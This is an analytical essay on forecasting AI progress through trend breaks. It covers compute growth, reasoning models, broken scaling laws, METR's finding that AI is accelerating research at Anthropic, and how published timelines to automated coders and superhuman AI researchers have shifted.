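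Evidence from ordinary work gives less support for an acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues that results from real work at OpenAI and Google are evidence against a general acceleration, and he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This is compatible with AECI, which covers well-specified tasks, but harder to reconcile with METR's explanation of the cause, because AI help can only keep speeding up research if models become more useful for the work that researchers do. METR (2026) had warned in July that research productivity is difficult to infer from the amount of code people produce.

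### When the growth rate is the threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of powerful models, treats the growth rate as a danger sign in itself. It sets a threshold at a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which Anthropic equates with a doubling of the pace. Crossing this threshold would be a trend break, so a forecast that assumes a constant slope will always conclude that Anthropic won't cross it.

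In May, before the November assessment, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI research. The staff survey was small and its questions were coarse. Anthropic also overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

In August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI was making its research significantly faster but did not yet believe it was going twice as fast as it would without AI. The company was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvement, according to Benzinga (2026). METR reviewed both the public August report and a private version, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration then under way, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group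 says*. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who was not on the assessment team, took the November findings and Anthropic's policy to show that the company had already crossed the threshold.

Part of the disagreement may come from two different comparisons. Anthropic's August statement compares the current pace of research with what it would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares the current pace of progress with the past. On METR's central figures, progress is 2 times as fast as before October 2025 and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The pace has therefore doubled by METR's comparison but not by Anthropic's. If progress is actually 3 times as fast as before and AI still accounts for 80% of the increase, AI makes it 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and Anthropic's pace has at least doubled by both comparisons.

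AECI isn't precise enough to show whether growth has doubled, because its interval for the speedup, 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, contains 2. If the old rate was about 15 points a year, a 1.7-fold speedup and a 2-fold speedup would lead to scores only 4.5 points apart after a full year. The uncertainty in a single model's score can be nearly that large, so it could take a year or more to detect that a threshold like this has been crossed. Anthropic could have crossed it well before its own tests showed this.

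On the day METR published, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would release its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including its position relative to the policy. The analysis will be easier to compare with METR's if Anthropic specifies the baseline for the doubling and separates the effect of AI from the effects of larger models and more RL.

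## Can trend breaks be anticipated?

METR measured Anthropic's acceleration about a year after it began. To anticipate a break, a forecaster has to predict whether it will happen, its direction, its timing and its size, and can get some of these right but not others. In 2018, for example, critics correctly predicted that growth in training compute would slow, but they didn't realise that it had probably slowed already.

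### Faster growth in training compute from about 2010

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collects estimates of the compute used to train 123 notable systems since 1952. Until about 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (95% interval 17 to 29), or grew about 1.5-fold a year. After that it doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0), or grew about 4.3-fold a year.

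The old rate of compute growth roughly matched Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This suggests that spending on the largest training runs had hardly grown. For compute to grow much faster than chips improved, researchers had to spend more each year or find hardware that suited their programs better.

Evidence that better hardware could help machine learning came years before the deep-learning trend break. By 2005, researchers had described how graphics processors (GPUs) could help, and by 2006 they were training image-recognition networks on them. Researchers at a 2009 workshop on speech recognition suggested that the field would need deep networks, which have many layers. Most histories date the break to September 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

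A well-informed observer in 2009 could have said that training compute might start to grow faster, and why. The date would have been much harder to predict, since it is unclear even in hindsight. Sevilla and colleagues found no visible jump, and their results barely change if the new period starts in 2010 or 2012. The size of the break depended on how much companies would later choose to spend, which observers couldn't have inferred from early experiments with GPUs.

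### OpenAI's compute trend of 2018

In May 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012. OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), but later accounts give 3.4 months. OpenAI warned that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

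Two months later, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) argued that experiments growing this fast would quickly become unaffordable. As *On AI and Compute* explains, the compute a dollar could buy was growing 4 to 12 times more slowly than the compute in the largest runs, so rising spending drove the trend.

These figures imply that the cost of the largest run was growing six- to ninefold a year. Sevilla and colleagues cite a rough estimate of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero. At that rate, the largest run three years later would have cost between $7 billion and $24 billion. It was therefore possible to calculate that the trend could last only a few more years. AI Impacts summarised Carey as expecting physical and financial limits "within the decade".

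The trend had already stopped by the time OpenAI published it. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, which found that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The published rate implied a more than 400-fold increase. The critics had used budget arithmetic to calculate the latest possible date for the slowdown, and it actually happened much earlier.

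Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI had probably combined two trends. In late 2015, large companies began to train a few models that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as other notable systems. The compute used by ordinary systems continued to double every 5.7 months, or grow about 1,500-fold over five years. A one-time jump of about 200-fold accounts for the rest of the 300,000-fold increase. Fitting one straight line to both groups makes this jump look like faster steady growth. After the jump, the compute used by the largest models doubled only about every 10 months.

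This explanation is tentative, because the researchers picked out the large models by eye and then set a statistical threshold that matched their selection. The data can also be read as a single trend whose doubling time lengthened from about four months to five after 2017.

Possible reasons for the slow growth in the largest training runs after 2016 include limited budgets, the difficulty of dividing a huge model among many processors, and the global chip shortage of 2020–22. Some companies may also have kept larger models secret. A forecaster in 2018 could have foreseen the budget limit but probably not the chip shortage.

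### Who foresaw the gains from reasoning?

Researchers had evidence years before o1 that inference compute could substitute for training compute. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, studied the trade-off with AlphaZero, DeepMind's method for training a network to play board games by having it play against itself. AlphaZero combines the network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and a larger search uses more inference compute.

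Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, he then varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512. A tenfold increase in training compute strengthened the player about as much as a fifteenfold increase in inference compute, so a developer could make up for less training with a larger search. Jones had not expected the two to be so easily interchangeable. His explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them. He didn't know whether his results would hold for other games.

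Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, extended the question to language models in July 2023, fourteen months before o1-preview. They compared five techniques, including search, generating many answers and choosing among them, and chain of thought. Relative to models such as GPT-4, they expected these exchanges to be possible without a loss of performance:

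| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

A hundredfold saving is roughly the difference in training compute between successive GPT generations. Villalobos and Atkinson concluded that on some tasks GPT-4 could simulate a model larger than any in existence, and that progress in some applications might be faster than expected. They predicted the largest gains on problems with many steps or easily checked answers, such as coding and formal math. The acceleration that followed in 2024 was clearest in programming and math.

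Their estimate of the size was also reasonable. Epoch AI later estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking together helped about as much as 10 times more pretraining compute, with a range of 1 to 100 times. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that some improvements made after training helped as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute, at under 1% of the cost.

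MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also gives some direct support for the exchange rate. It compares models at a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, about 14 times as many. This is within the range of 10 to 100 that Villalobos and Atkinson gave for most language tasks. Inference compute probably increased less than 14-fold, because models with less training compute tend to have fewer parameters and so need fewer operations per token.

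However, Villalobos and Atkinson were wrong about how companies would use inference compute. They expected developers to keep it low in products with many users and reserve the amplified models for special purposes, but OpenAI sold its reasoning models to the public. They also couldn't quantify the trade-off for chain of thought, the technique closest to what o1 did. None of their five techniques involved training a language model by RL to make good use of long reasoning.

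By 2022, researchers had shown that language models solve more reasoning problems when they write out intermediate steps. In 2023, OpenAI published work on process supervision, in which a model is rewarded for each correct step instead of only for the final answer. These results made it plausible that training could improve long reasoning, but they didn't show which method would succeed first. DeepSeek later trained R1-Zero without scoring individual steps.

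By mid-2023, a careful reader could have predicted from this work the direction of the change, the kinds of task that would benefit most and the rough size of the gain, but not the date. RL improves a model only if the model already solves some problems, so the date depended on when pretrained models would be good enough and when a company would scale up the training. OpenAI's researchers presumably knew about their progress months before the release, but outsiders did not.

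### What can a broken scaling law predict?

A forecaster without inside information might hope to find signs of a break in the earlier data. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, developed a formula for curves that change slope. With one break, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−c₁ · f)

Here y is a measure of performance such as the error rate, and x is the quantity being increased, such as training data or compute. As x grows, y approaches a, and b sets the height of the curve. When a is zero, the curve on logarithmic axes is nearly a straight line with slope −c₀ well before the break at x = d, and nearly a straight line with slope −(c₀ + c₁) well after it. A smaller f makes the break sharper. Each additional break adds another factor in square brackets.

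The formula can describe an error rate that rises before it falls again, which an ordinary power law cannot. With enough breaks it can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data is weak evidence that it can forecast. Caballero and colleagues therefore tested it on larger values of x that they had left out of the fit. It predicted these better than all four simpler formulas they compared it with on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In most of these tests, though, the fitted data already included the region around a break.

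Before a sharp break, the data contain almost no trace of it. The table shows how far the error falls below the old line when c₁ is 1 and a is zero:

| x as a multiple of d | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 3% |
| 2 | 67% | 50% |

Halfway to a gradual break, the error is already a third below the old trend line. If the break is sharp, the difference at that point is only one part in 10,000, which is far too small to measure with real data.

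Caballero and colleagues tested whether their formula could predict a break in the performance of small networks learning to add four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples. Although each data point was the average of more than 1,000 training runs, the formula could predict the rest of the curve only when the data extended to at least 720 examples. On a simulated curve without any noise, they still needed data up to 415, almost exactly the location of the break. They concluded that no existing method can extrapolate past a sufficiently sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

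Forecasters of AI progress have much less data, because each model on a capability chart is a single result, not an average of 1,000 runs. Many breaks also come from a change of method. Even a perfectly measured scaling curve for pretraining could not have shown when OpenAI would add reasoning training, because the curve described only pretraining.

Forecasters can still allow for breaks they can't see in the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give only a single estimate. A Bayesian method instead gives a range of possible curves with probabilities. But if the data contain no evidence about a future break, its probability depends on the assumptions chosen beforehand, so the forecaster needs to know how often trends break.

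### How often do trends break?

AI has too short a history for a reliable base rate. A simple model assumes that breaks occur at random at a constant average rate. If there are k breaks in T years, the estimated chance of at least one in the next h years is

P = 1 − e^(−k · h / T)

The result for the next five years depends heavily on which history the forecaster uses:

| History | Breaks counted | Chance of a break within five years |
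|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 1952–2022 | 2 | 13% |
| Training compute, 2010–2022, leaving out the initial break | 1 | 34% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, December 2021 to September 2026 | 1 | 65% |

The two breaks in the first row are the faster growth from about 2010 and the less certain jump to very large models in late 2015. The second row leaves out the 2010 break because the period was chosen to start there, so counting it would inflate the rate.

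The higher estimates may suit the present better, because companies now change their methods and spending much faster than researchers did in the 1970s. But each is based on a single break, and people are more likely to study and publicise a trend that has broken than one that hasn't. A five-year forecast should therefore allow for a substantial chance of a break, but these counts aren't enough to narrow that chance to a useful range or to predict the break's direction or size.

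### Forecasts of the 2026 speed-up

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reportedly expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. That spring, Anthropic's staff said that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. According to Todd, Greenblatt put the true gain in labour productivity at about 1.6 times. Todd converted this into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, which is within the range Greenblatt reportedly expected.

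METR's central estimate is that progress at Anthropic in October was twice the old pace. If METR is right that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI help alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Both numbers are above Greenblatt's range. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, Todd's conversion implies that a 1.7-fold speedup requires about a fourfold gain in labour. Anthropic's staff had claimed a labour gain of that size in the spring, but Greenblatt's lower figure could have been right then if the tools improved by October.

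Greenblatt's forecast was probably too low, but METR's estimate is too uncertain to be sure. METR would not be surprised if the total speedup were only 1.3 times. If AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, it would make progress 1.23 times as fast, which is within the forecast range.

Other forecasters had expected progress to slow in 2026 as RL approached the limits of available compute. In the spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. He thought AI help was too weak to explain Mythos Preview's scores, and that chance or an unusually large training run was more plausible. METR's later findings are evidence against either of these explaining the whole acceleration.

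However, Todd chose a useful indicator. He wrote that he would watch Anthropic's index most closely because it probably gave more weight to coding and agent tasks, the skills most likely to speed up AI research. That index later showed the acceleration, while Epoch AI's did not.

As with reasoning, people knew how such a speedup could happen well before anyone could say when it would matter. Anthropic and OpenAI openly aimed to automate AI research, and Villalobos and Atkinson had suggested in 2023 that companies might use amplified models to speed up their own work.

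Across the four cases, forecasters could learn more about direction than about timing:

| Break | Direction | Timing | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster compute growth from about 2010 | Plausible from GPU research | Unclear even in hindsight | Unknown beforehand |
| Slower growth in the largest runs after 2017 | Correctly predicted | Earlier than the budget limit | Unknown beforehand |
| Reasoning models in 2024 | Predictable for some tasks | Unknown beforehand | Roughly predictable |
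| Faster progress at Anthropic since late 2025 | Disputed | Unknown beforehand | Probably underestimated |

Forecasters can predict when growth in an input such as training compute will end better than they can predict when a new method will arrive, because budgets and chip supplies limit how long the growth can last. But a slowdown in one input doesn't necessarily slow capability growth. Frontier training compute grew more slowly after 2023, yet progress sped up because developers had found another way to improve their models.

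### Which indicators could give a warning?

An indicator is most useful if it measures a cause of progress and changes before benchmark scores do. Several candidates do both, but most of the data are private.

A high share of training compute going to reinforcement learning (RL) can be an early sign of a slowdown, because RL compute can't keep growing faster than the total budget once it makes up much of that budget. Developers know this share exactly, but outsiders have to rely on occasional disclosures, such as DeepSeek's figures for R1 and xAI's chart for Grok 4. The share also covers only one input, so better pretraining could hide the effect of slower RL growth.

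Pretraining loss is available before a model has gone through RL and its final tests, so a sudden fall could signal an acceleration months ahead. However, it is not known how a given fall affects capability scores. Outsiders also learn of these falls late. OpenAI published its losses nine months after the break of February 2026.

The scores of unreleased models are closer to what forecasters want to predict. They shorten the detection lag by the time between the end of training and the public release, but they don't reveal a break before it happens. Anthropic's staff and METR's assessors could see such scores before the public. A high score for one large model may still reflect a level jump, so the indicator is more reliable when several models stay above the old trend line.

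Tracking AI's share of research work could help anticipate an acceleration that feeds on itself. If AI does a share q of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, research can go at most 1/(1 − q) times as fast. An increase from 10% to 20% raises this limit only from 1.11 to 1.25, but an increase from 80% to 90% raises it from 5 to 10. A steady rise in the share could therefore produce little visible effect for a long time and then a rapid speedup. A company measuring this share has to decide what counts as work done by AI, and outsiders can't check those judgements without access to its records.

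Outsiders can follow revenue and the price of compute more easily. According to Todd, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Part of this apparent acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, because Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold.

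An invented example shows how large this effect can be. One company starts with revenue of $10 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $1 billion and grows tenfold a year. Their combined revenue rises from $11 billion to $45 billion after one year and $222.5 billion after two. It grows 4.1-fold in the first year and 4.9-fold in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed.

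Compute prices could rise if better AI makes each processor more valuable. Todd reports that the price of renting compute had historically fallen by about 30% a year but rose by 30% over four months in early 2026. He suggests the increase could be an early sign of rapid algorithmic progress or a temporary effect of demand for new coding products. A chip shortage could also raise prices, so outsiders would need to check chip supply before treating a price rise as a warning.

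## How does a trend break change the forecast date of a threshold?

Forecasters can rarely tell when a trend will break, so they need to know how wrong a forecast becomes if it does. When the threshold is a fixed number, they can calculate the error with simple arithmetic from the kind of break and how much growth is still needed when the break happens.

### From a doubling time to a date

Suppose the 50% time horizon is h₀ today and doubles every T months. After t months it is h₀ · 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to a threshold H and solving for t gives the waiting time:

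t = T · log₂(H / h₀)

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the current horizon and the threshold.

Kwa and colleagues chose a threshold of one work month, or 167 hours, partly because new employees start to generate value after about a month. An AI with a horizon that long might be able to learn the context of a job as a new employee does. On METR's enlarged task suite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour. Going from one hour to 167 takes 7.4 doublings, and the three doubling times that METR published in January 2026 lead to very different dates:

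| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 48 months | February 2029 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 32 months | October 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 21 months | December 2026 |

These dates are illustrations, because each assumes that the doubling time never changes. Claude Opus 4.6 allows an early check. When it came out, just over eleven months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the three lines had reached 3.4, 6.3 and 15 hours. METR measured the model at 12 hours, or about 7 without METR's public tasks, so the slowest line looks too low and either of the others could be right. Time Horizon 1.1 can't test the December 2026 date, because its estimates are unreliable above 16 hours and a work month is ten times that.

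An error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date much more than an error in the current horizon does. In the o1 forecast by Kwa and colleagues, a doubling time twice as long would double the wait, adding 4.8 years. Halving the current horizon would add only 0.6 years, the time needed for one more doubling.

In the table's middle row, uncertainty about the doubling time also moves the date more than uncertainty about the model's current time horizon. METR's 95% interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, 32 to 106 minutes, puts the date between July 2027 and February 2028. The interval for the doubling time, 107 to 161 days, puts it between April 2027 and May 2028. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds a fixed number of doublings. If the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, it reaches the threshold two doublings later, or almost nine months at the middle rate.

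### A break on the way

Suppose the horizon starts at one hour and doubles every seven months, but after 12 months the doubling time falls to four months. The horizon doubles 1.7 times in the first year, which leaves 5.7 doublings to reach a work month. At four months each, these take another 23 months, so the horizon reaches a work month after 35 months instead of 52.

The saving of 17 months is the number of doublings left at the break multiplied by the change in doubling time:

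error = (doublings left) · (old T − new T)

A slope change therefore moves the forecast dates of distant thresholds more than those of near ones, while a level jump moves all later dates by the same amount. The table compares the slope change with a one-time doubling of the horizon in month 12, after which the old rate resumes.

| Threshold | No break | Slope change | Level jump |
|---|---|---|---|
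| 8 hours | 21 months | 17 months | 14 months |
| 40 hours | 37 months | 26 months | 30 months |
| 167 hours | 52 months | 35 months | 45 months |
| 2,000 hours (a work year) | 77 months | 49 months | 70 months |

The jump brings the forecast date of every threshold forward by seven months, the time one doubling used to take. The slope change brings the nearest threshold forward by four months and the furthest by 28. Overlooking the jump would be the larger mistake for an eight-hour threshold, but overlooking the slope change would be far worse for a work-year threshold.

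On an index that rises in a straight line, the time to reach a threshold is the gap in points divided by the points gained per year. Anthropic's earlier frontier models gained 13.6 points a year on AECI, so a threshold 30 points away would take 26 months to reach. The wait falls to 21 months if Claude Mythos Preview was only a one-time jump of 5.8 points, and to 14 months if growth became 1.9 times as fast, as METR estimates.

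Mythos Preview would be a jump of this kind if its scores came from an unusually large increase in training compute, as Todd suggested. He noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A forecaster who treats a jump like this as a new slope will predict dates for distant thresholds that are much too early.

Smooth curvature has an even larger effect. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches a work month after 38 months. It becomes infinite after 70 months, because infinitely many doublings fit into that time. If each doubling takes 20% less time, the horizon reaches a work month after 28 months and becomes infinite after 35. The two cases are hard to tell apart from the first few doublings. Zvi Mowshowitz makes the same point about forecasts of AI research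 in *Quickly, There's No Time*, where he says that small differences in acceleration can lead to large differences in dates.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval of late 2028 to early 2031 for when AI would reach the work-month threshold. The interval is only about two years wide because nearly all of their refitted trends had similar slopes. Most of its width came from the choice of tasks and from random variation in the models' attempts.

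A regression interval covers the range of slopes that could have produced the past data, and it holds only if the slope stays the same until the threshold is reached. Break tests don't remove that condition. The methods surveyed in *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) test for breaks retrospectively in a given sample and put confidence intervals around their dates, but a precise date for a past break doesn't show whether another will follow.

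A forecaster can include future breaks by mixing several possible futures. Suppose a threshold is eight doublings away and the doubling time is four months, with a standard error of 0.3 months. With a single trend, the wait is 32 months and its 95% interval is 27 to 37 months. Now suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the rate will last and a 25% chance each that it will slow down or speed up in month eight, with six doublings left:

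| Future | Probability | Doubling time after month 8 | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 25% | 2 months | 20 months |
| Same rate | 50% | 4 months | 32 months |
| Slower | 25% | 7 months | 50 months |

If each wait has the same percentage error as the single trend, the 95% interval of the mixture runs from about 18 to 55 months. This is almost four times as wide as the single-trend interval, although the median is still 32 months. The single-trend interval contains the true date only about 48% of the time, instead of 95%. A slowdown moves the date further than a speedup does, because a speedup can't save more time than is left.

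The probabilities in a mixture are judgements, and well-informed people disagree about them. *METR Time Horizons* forecast a return to a slower pace by 2027. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If a forecaster gives either view a 25% chance, an interval as narrow as the regression's would understate their uncertainty.

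### How published forecasts have moved

Kwa and colleagues also made a version of the first work-month forecast using only the models from 2024 and early 2025. This moved the date about two and a half years earlier, from late 2029 into 2027, with half of the probability falling in 2027 and early 2028. The whole difference comes from the slope, since eight doublings take 912 fewer days (two and a half years) at 104 days each than at 218.

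Other revisions have several causes. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, regularly updates its forecast for an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading developer would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In December 2025, the group's new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model did. No trend had slowed enough to explain the whole delay. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a significant part of it came from expecting less help from AI before coding was fully automated.

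In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but he lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

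Lifland's comments on the update let us estimate how much each change mattered. With Kokotajlo's other assumptions, a doubling time of 4.5 months instead of 4 moves the date from June to October 2028, according to AI Futures Project. If each half-month change in doubling time shifts the date by four months, the full cut from 5.5 to 4 months brings it forward by about a year. The lower requirement removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward by about another six months at the new rate. Together these account for the revision of roughly a year and a half, with about two thirds of it due to the faster trend.

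Even that part came only partly from new progress. METR's change of task suite had already cut its estimate of the post-2023 doubling time from 5.4 to 4.3 months, mostly by measuring existing models again. That drop is nearly as large as the whole change in the AI Futures Project's estimate. The project also cites new models that stayed on the fast trend, but a forecaster who had used the new suite from the start might have revised the date much less.

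Disagreement about the threshold can change the forecast date as much as disagreement about the slope. Lifland thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of 125 years, compared with Kokotajlo's one year. Switching to Lifland's requirement moves the date from October 2028 to December 2029. A factor of 125 is about seven doublings, so if growth stayed exponential at 4.5 months per doubling, the gap between the two forecasts would be 31 months. It is only 14 months, so the model's doublings must get shorter along the way.

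#### From August to November 2026

In August, the group's medians moved only slightly earlier. It had added two methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and one based on the revenue of AI companies. AI Futures Project explained that these gave nearly the same dates as the time horizon method, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But agreement between extrapolations does little to protect a forecast against a trend break, because if progress in general speeds up, all three methods will give dates that are too late.

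Lifland and his colleague Brendan Halstead both allowed for unknown problems with the model by making their forecasts later, which accounted for a possible slowdown but not a speedup. Halstead, for example, thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%.

Three months later, METR published its report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the report to calculate that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

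The revised forecast is for a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that a company would prefer to a staff of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave such an AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, all the forecasters expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors.

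Their separate methods show how much of this revision depends on further acceleration:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, using only runs with a 1.7-fold speedup in November | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research skill, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation levels, extended | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of AI's help, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

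The straight line gives a date in 2027 even though it assumes that automation won't speed up progress any further. Most of the revision therefore comes from the faster rate that METR reported. Further acceleration and a higher estimate of current research skill bring the date forward by another five to seven months. When the forecasters also required the model to match a speedup of 1.2 times in May, its dates moved later, because a higher starting point implies slower growth since then.

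Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind the revision. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), one sceptic wrote that METR's report "is missing too much", and Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3 times, which would remove much of the reason for the revision.

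Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worries that some people are overreacting, and questions whether their forecasts should be so sensitive to the exact points on Anthropic's chart. He also thinks many of them should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

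### What forecasters can do about breaks

Economists have studied this problem for decades, because inflation, economic growth and exchange rates also shift without warning. Michael Clements and David Hendry studied how breaks make forecasts fail and how to correct for them afterwards. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann studied how much old data to keep. Each of the main remedies reduces the error from a break but makes the forecast more sensitive to noise.

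#### Shorter windows

The simplest remedy is to drop old data. An expanding window uses every observation, while a rolling window uses only the most recent ones. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a study of call centres, notes that rolling windows cope better with breaks but use fewer observations, and that their length is arbitrary. When the researchers repeated their work with a rolling window of 371 observations, much the same kinds of model performed best. METR's three doubling times also come from three different windows, but in that case the choice of window moves the forecast date by more than two years.

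*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) proposes a rule for choosing how many recent observations to use. In one example, the mean of a series changes after 250 of its 500 observations. An average over all 500 is wrong by about half the change, while an average over the last 250 uses only data from after the change. The rule picks the short window if the squared difference between the two averages exceeds a cutoff. Otherwise it picks the long window, because averaging more observations reduces noise.

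Rules that choose the window from the data can work well. In the simulations of *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026), they barely increased the forecast error when there was no break. When there was a break or a gradual change, the error was at least 28% lower than with all the data. But METR fitted its trend on the new suite to only 11 frontier models, far too few to choose a window reliably.

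Halving the window makes the standard error of the slope about 2.8 times as large, because there are half as many models and they are spread over half the time. The table shows the typical error in the estimated growth rate, in doublings a year, if METR measures a new frontier model every two months and the measurement errors are independent, with a standard error of half a doubling. In the last column, the doubling time fell a year ago from seven months to four, so the growth rate rose from 1.7 doublings a year to 3.

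| Window | No break | Break a year ago |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 2 years | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| 3 years | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| Average of the three | 0.25 | 0.58 |

The one-year window is best after the break because it contains only data from after the break. If there was no break, its error is more than four times that of the three-year window, so a forecaster who shortens the window after every apparent acceleration will often make the estimate worse.

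#### Averaging across windows

The last row of the table supports averaging. After a break, the average does almost as well as the one-year window, and without a break its error is less than half that of the one-year window. Averaging is never the best choice, but it doesn't require the forecaster to know whether the trend has broken. The drawback is that after a break, the average stays biased for as long as the longer windows contain data from before the break.

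Averaging METR's three growth rates gives a doubling time of about 125 days, so a horizon of one hour in February 2025 would reach a work month in September 2027. The average leans towards the newer rate because the windows overlap and all three include recent models. Lifland similarly chose a doubling time of 4.5 months, saying he gave slightly more weight than Kokotajlo to growth returning to a rate between the current trend and the older, slower one.

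#### Corrections after a miss

A forecaster can also keep the slope and move the line to the latest result. This fully corrects the forecast after a level jump, but only partly after a slope change. In the earlier example, the doubling time fell from seven months to four in month 12. By month 24, the horizon is 1.3 doublings above the old line. Moving the line up by that amount while keeping the seven-month doubling time changes the predicted date for the work month from month 52 to month 43, but the true date is month 35. This removes about half of the error, and the forecaster will have to correct again.

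Shifting the trend line to match the latest model can also make the forecast worse. METR's estimates for single models are often uncertain by a factor of two in each direction. If measurement error alone puts the latest model at twice the trend value, the shift wrongly makes the forecast date seven months earlier.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) used simulated series with a break to test forecast corrections based on past errors. In one set of simulations, the break made the series less persistent, so that one period's value had less influence on the next. The corrections lowered the squared forecast error by about a quarter over the whole sample but raised it by 11 to 21% after the break. When the break made the series more persistent, the corrections lowered the error after the break by 38 to 45%. In every case, they did worse in the first 12 periods after the break than later.

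The AI Futures Project uses a correction of this kind when it compares events with *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025. In April 2026, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, which implied that the automated coder would arrive in 2028. By August, the group estimated the pace at 70 to 90%, and a pace of 75% implied arrival in mid-2027. The method assumes that the ratio will stay constant for the rest of the scenario, so a trend break can make its forecast wrong as easily as it can a straight-line extrapolation.

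Waiting for a second miss in the same direction reduces the risk of reacting to noise, but it also delays detection of a real trend break. The researcher at Redwood Research who raised his forecasts for 2026 waited in this way. Claude Opus 4.5 and Codex 5.2 were both well above his expectations, but he updated only a little because some models are bound to be large jumps. He changed his mind when Claude Opus 4.6 also exceeded his expectations.

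### Are trends still useful?

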